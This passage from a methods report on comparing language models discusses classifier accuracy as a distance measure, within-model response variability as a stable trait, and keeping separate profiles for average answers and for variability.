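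These results make it very unlikely that the differences between models are mostly decoding noise, but they don't show that models form clusters. A classifier's training labels set the number of models in advance, and it learns any features that separate them. It would succeed even if the models were all equally far apart.

High accuracy is also a poor measure of distance. If a classifier distinguishes the models in each of two pairs 99% of the time, its accuracy can't show which pair is more alike. The classifier can also separate close relatives because their styles differ. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B with 96.8% accuracy, although one is a direct descendant of the other.

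A classifier's accuracy is more useful for grouping models when it is well below 100%. Sun and colleagues' classifier told four sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model apart with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. For pairs of these sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. For pairs of models from different families, it was above 90% with one exception. Models from the same family were therefore harder to tell apart, which supports grouping by family.

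### Variability as a trait

Variation within a model, treated so far as noise to measure and remove, can also be a trait worth comparing between models. If one doctor always gives the same diagnosis for the same symptoms and another changes it from day to day, a patient would want to know that, even if the two doctors agree on average.

The best evidence that variability is a stable trait comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, at a requested temperature of 1. They used two measures of how much each model's responses to the same question varied. The first used embeddings, which mainly reflect meaning. The second used file compression, which stores two texts in less space if they share phrases or patterns.

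On the embedding measure, the average distance between two responses from the same model ranged from 0.134 for the most consistent model to 0.273 for the most varied. Tieman and Markou then ranked the models by variability on each question and compared the rankings using *Kendall's W*, which is 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement and 1 if they are identical. *W* was 0.357 for embeddings and 0.538 for compression.

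A W of 0.357 means the rankings for any two questions correlate at about 0.35 on average, so a single question is a poor guide to how variable a model is in general. But if that correlation is typical, averaging over ten questions would give a reliability of about 0.84, and over all 100, about 0.98. Under these settings, some models are more variable than others across many subjects.

Variability is still a trait of the configuration, not of the weights alone. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measurements include the effects of the interface and sampling procedure. They reached 29 of the 38 models through OpenRouter and the other nine through their developers. If a service ignored the requested settings, that could have made a model look more or less variable. Repeating the ranking at another temperature and on another host would test this.

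The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.85 across models, but they ordered 115 of the 703 pairs of models differently. Mistral Nemo and two configurations of GPT-5.6 Terra varied less in their patterns of text than their variation in meaning would predict. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 varied more, which could happen if it often expressed the same idea in different words. Analysts should therefore specify which kind of variability they measure.

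The paper's title refers to a different result. Models that differed more on a compression measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. That measure compares different models, so the result doesn't show that variability within a model predicts its mistakes. The measure also doesn't isolate differences between models' average responses, because it compares individual responses from each pair of models. Amounts that each model adds to all its distances accounted for 58.6% of the variation in the rank of the compression distances. Either varied responses or an unusual writing style would increase all of a model's distances.

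The evidence that sensitivity to wording is a trait is weaker. On the cultural map, a change of tone moved some models much further than others, so models clearly differ in sensitivity on a given task. To show that sensitivity is a general trait, an analyst would have to rank models by it on one set of items and find a similar ranking on another.

### Keeping two profiles

An analyst who cares about both kinds of difference can give each model two profiles, one for its average answers and one for its variability. Suppose three models rate a policy from 1 to 5. The first always gives it 3, the second gives it only 1s and 5s, equally often, and the third always gives it 5.

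| Pair | Squared gap between averages | Gap between standard deviations | Expected squared distance, one answer each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and second | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First and third | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second and third | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With one answer from each model, the first model looks equally far from the other two. The separate profiles show that it matches the second in average opinion and the third in consistency.

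For an item with two options and one wording, the second profile adds no information about sampling. If a model chooses tea 70% of the time, the variance of its answers must be 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Variability becomes a separate trait when the answers are ratings or free text, or when the item has several wordings. With ten wordings, for example, a model might choose tea 70% of the time under each one, or always under seven and never under the other three.

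Both profiles require repeated samples. Greedy decoding removes most of the variability and can also make the averages less accurate. For all ten models in *Machine individuality*, averages of sampled ratings matched human ratings better than greedy ratings did. The variability profile can reuse each model's sampling and wording variances, on a logarithmic scale when some models vary many times more than others. The variance estimates are noisy too, so the analyst should calculate them in two replicate sets and check that they agree.

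| Question | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Do the models hold similar opinions? | Average answers, after subtracting the noise floor |
| Do the models share an ancestor? | Average answers, since a change of temperature can alter variability without any change in the weights |
| Will a model give two users the same answer? | Sampling variability |
| Will rephrasing a question change the answer? | Wording variability |
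| How different will two models' next replies be? | Distances between single responses, which combine both profiles |
| Is a company serving the model it advertises? | The full distribution of answers, since a change in either profile could reveal a substitution |
| Are models converging? | Both profiles over time, reported separately |
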